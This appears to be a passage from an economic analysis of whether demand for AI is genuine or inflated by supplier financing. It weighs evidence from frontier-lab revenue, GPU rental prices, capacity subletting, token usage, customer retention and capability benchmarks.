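Labs also hold back their best models for a while before releasing them, so revenue lags behind what they have built. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. At the average pace of Claude's gains since February 2025, that is a lead of about four months. An internal model from September had already scored 181.8.

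A lab may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Sales of its existing models can grow in the meantime.

OpenAI's revenue, for example, is not currently tracking its technical progress. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's revenue nevertheless stalled in the autumn, partly because GPT-6.2 was unpopular with some early testers. Forlini quotes one who preferred a rival model for coding but praised the way GPT-6.2 operates a computer.

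Loss isn't a complete measure of capability either, because labs train models further after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on AECI, while o3 scored 149. The comparison between the companies' models is less exact, since Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that growth in OpenAI's capability scores has not sped up as much as its loss has improved, and that researchers disagree about why.

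### Checks that do not depend on suppliers' accounts

Outsiders can test demand without knowing which sales a supplier funded. If demand would disappear without supplier money, several other measurements should eventually show that.

| Measurement | What it would show if demand were hollow |
|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Rents fall for old and new chips alike and do not recover |
| Use of capacity | Chips sit idle, and tenants cannot find anyone to take them over |
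| Tokens processed | Paid use falls when credits and discounts end, even if free use continues |
| Customer retention | Existing customers spend less each year, and new ones hide the loss |
| Surveys of paid use | Few buyers pay from their own budgets or would pay a higher price |
| Capability tests | Nothing directly, since financed chips can also improve models |

**Chip rental prices.** Rents were rising strongly until the autumn. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. This is quite good evidence of demand, because the H100 is an old chip and newer ones do far more work. The March price is still well below the $6.62 that IntuitionLabs gives for late 2023, during an earlier shortage.

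财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026) relays a report that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used to train models were still rising.

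The causes 财联社 gives are a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, left by new American export controls, and lower demand from AI companies, caused by expensive finance and delays in building data centres. The price pattern fits a surplus of new chips better than a general lack of customers. In the week to 28 November, EconoTimes found that rents fell 5.7% for the B300, the most expensive of the four Nvidia chips it tracks, but rose 14.7% for the older H200 and 2.1% for the H100. With fewer customers overall, rents for older chips should have fallen too, because those chips cost more to run for the same output.

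A single week proves little, though, and prices are also uncertain. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. The fall in multi-year rents is more worrying because those contracts reflect what customers expect to need several years from now.

Supplier money can support rents as well as sales. Labs and neoclouds pay rent partly with suppliers' investments, and Nvidia has promised some clouds that it will rent capacity they cannot sell. Stable rents are therefore weaker evidence of independent demand than they look, and a fall in rents despite this support deserves more attention.

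**Use of capacity.** In early 2026, customers who had rented chips would not give them up even as prices rose, according to SemiAnalysis. By December, some were trying to sublet them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that earns tens of millions of dollars a month and resells computing to other firms.

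Subletting is an early warning of a glut, but not yet proof of one. A developer may need thousands of chips for a training run and few between runs, and it can sublet the spare capacity only if someone else wants it. If there were little real demand, the signs would be worse: capacity offered for sublet would go unrented, and start-ups would default on their rent.

Even if labs used all their chips, demand could still be hollow, because labs can keep chips busy with research. It would help more to know how much computing serves paying customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic's own accounts suggest that serving customers made up at most about a quarter of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

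**Tokens processed.** Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and businesses usually pay by the token. Token counts are a better measure of use than chip sales, because how much work each chip does keeps changing. SemiAnalysis estimates that, when running frontier models, Blackwell chips can now generate 30 times as many tokens a second as the previous generation did a year ago. So use could grow enormously while customers bought fewer chips.

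EconoTimes reported in November that paid use of AI models had climbed 79% as average prices fell. A healthy, competitive market would produce that pattern, but it is less reassuring if some of the use came from start-ups spending investors' money. Some of it probably also came from people who were only trying out new models released that month.

A single lab's token usage can be a misleading measure of demand for AI, since customers switch between labs. 虎嗅网 puts GPT-6.2's share of spending on models through APIs at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has been gaining share on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. At least part of OpenAI's loss therefore went to a rival and isn't evidence of weaker demand for AI in general.

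Customer retention usually means what the customers of a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. If 100 customers paid $10 million last year and the same 100 pay $13 million now, retention is 130%. New customers do not count, so signing them cannot hide existing customers leaving or spending less. If demand depended on credits and venture funding, retention would fall well below 100% as those ran out.

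OpenAI's run rate reportedly stayed flat for two months. The company almost certainly gained some paying customers in that time, so its existing customers as a group probably spent less. But the period is short, the figures come from leaks, and OpenAI told Fortune that its run rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. The flat run rate also doesn't show whether customers left because they did not need AI or because they preferred Claude.

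A useful survey of paid AI use would ask buyers who pays their AI bill, whether they use free credits, and what they would do if the price doubled. Suppliers' accounting could not affect the answers, because they would come directly from buyers.

OpenAI said on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. This is the company's own count and not a survey, but it is still informative because subscribers pay with their own money or their employers', and it is hard to see how Nvidia or Amazon could be funding many of them. Each user pays little, though. OpenAI's run rate includes about $3 billion from advertising, so even if all the rest came from these users, they would pay less than $40 a month on average. The true average is lower because OpenAI also sells directly to businesses.

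SemiAnalysis says its spending on Claude has reached an annual rate of $10.95 million, and that this lets it outcompete its rivals. Surveys should look for answers like this, which explain what a firm gets for its money. But SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry, so its income would shrink in a bust.

**Capability tests** can check whether revenue growth reflects more capable AI, which evidence about customers cannot do. If revenue rose for several years while test scores did not improve, the cause would be adoption, higher prices or supplier money. But scores have been rising quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the previous two. The index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before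 answering, appeared.

METR's time horizons have become harder to use as a check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If a stronger model did much better, METR might not be able to tell by how much.

METR has therefore also examined progress from inside a lab. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds, without relying on revenue, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The finding depends on Anthropic's cooperation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.
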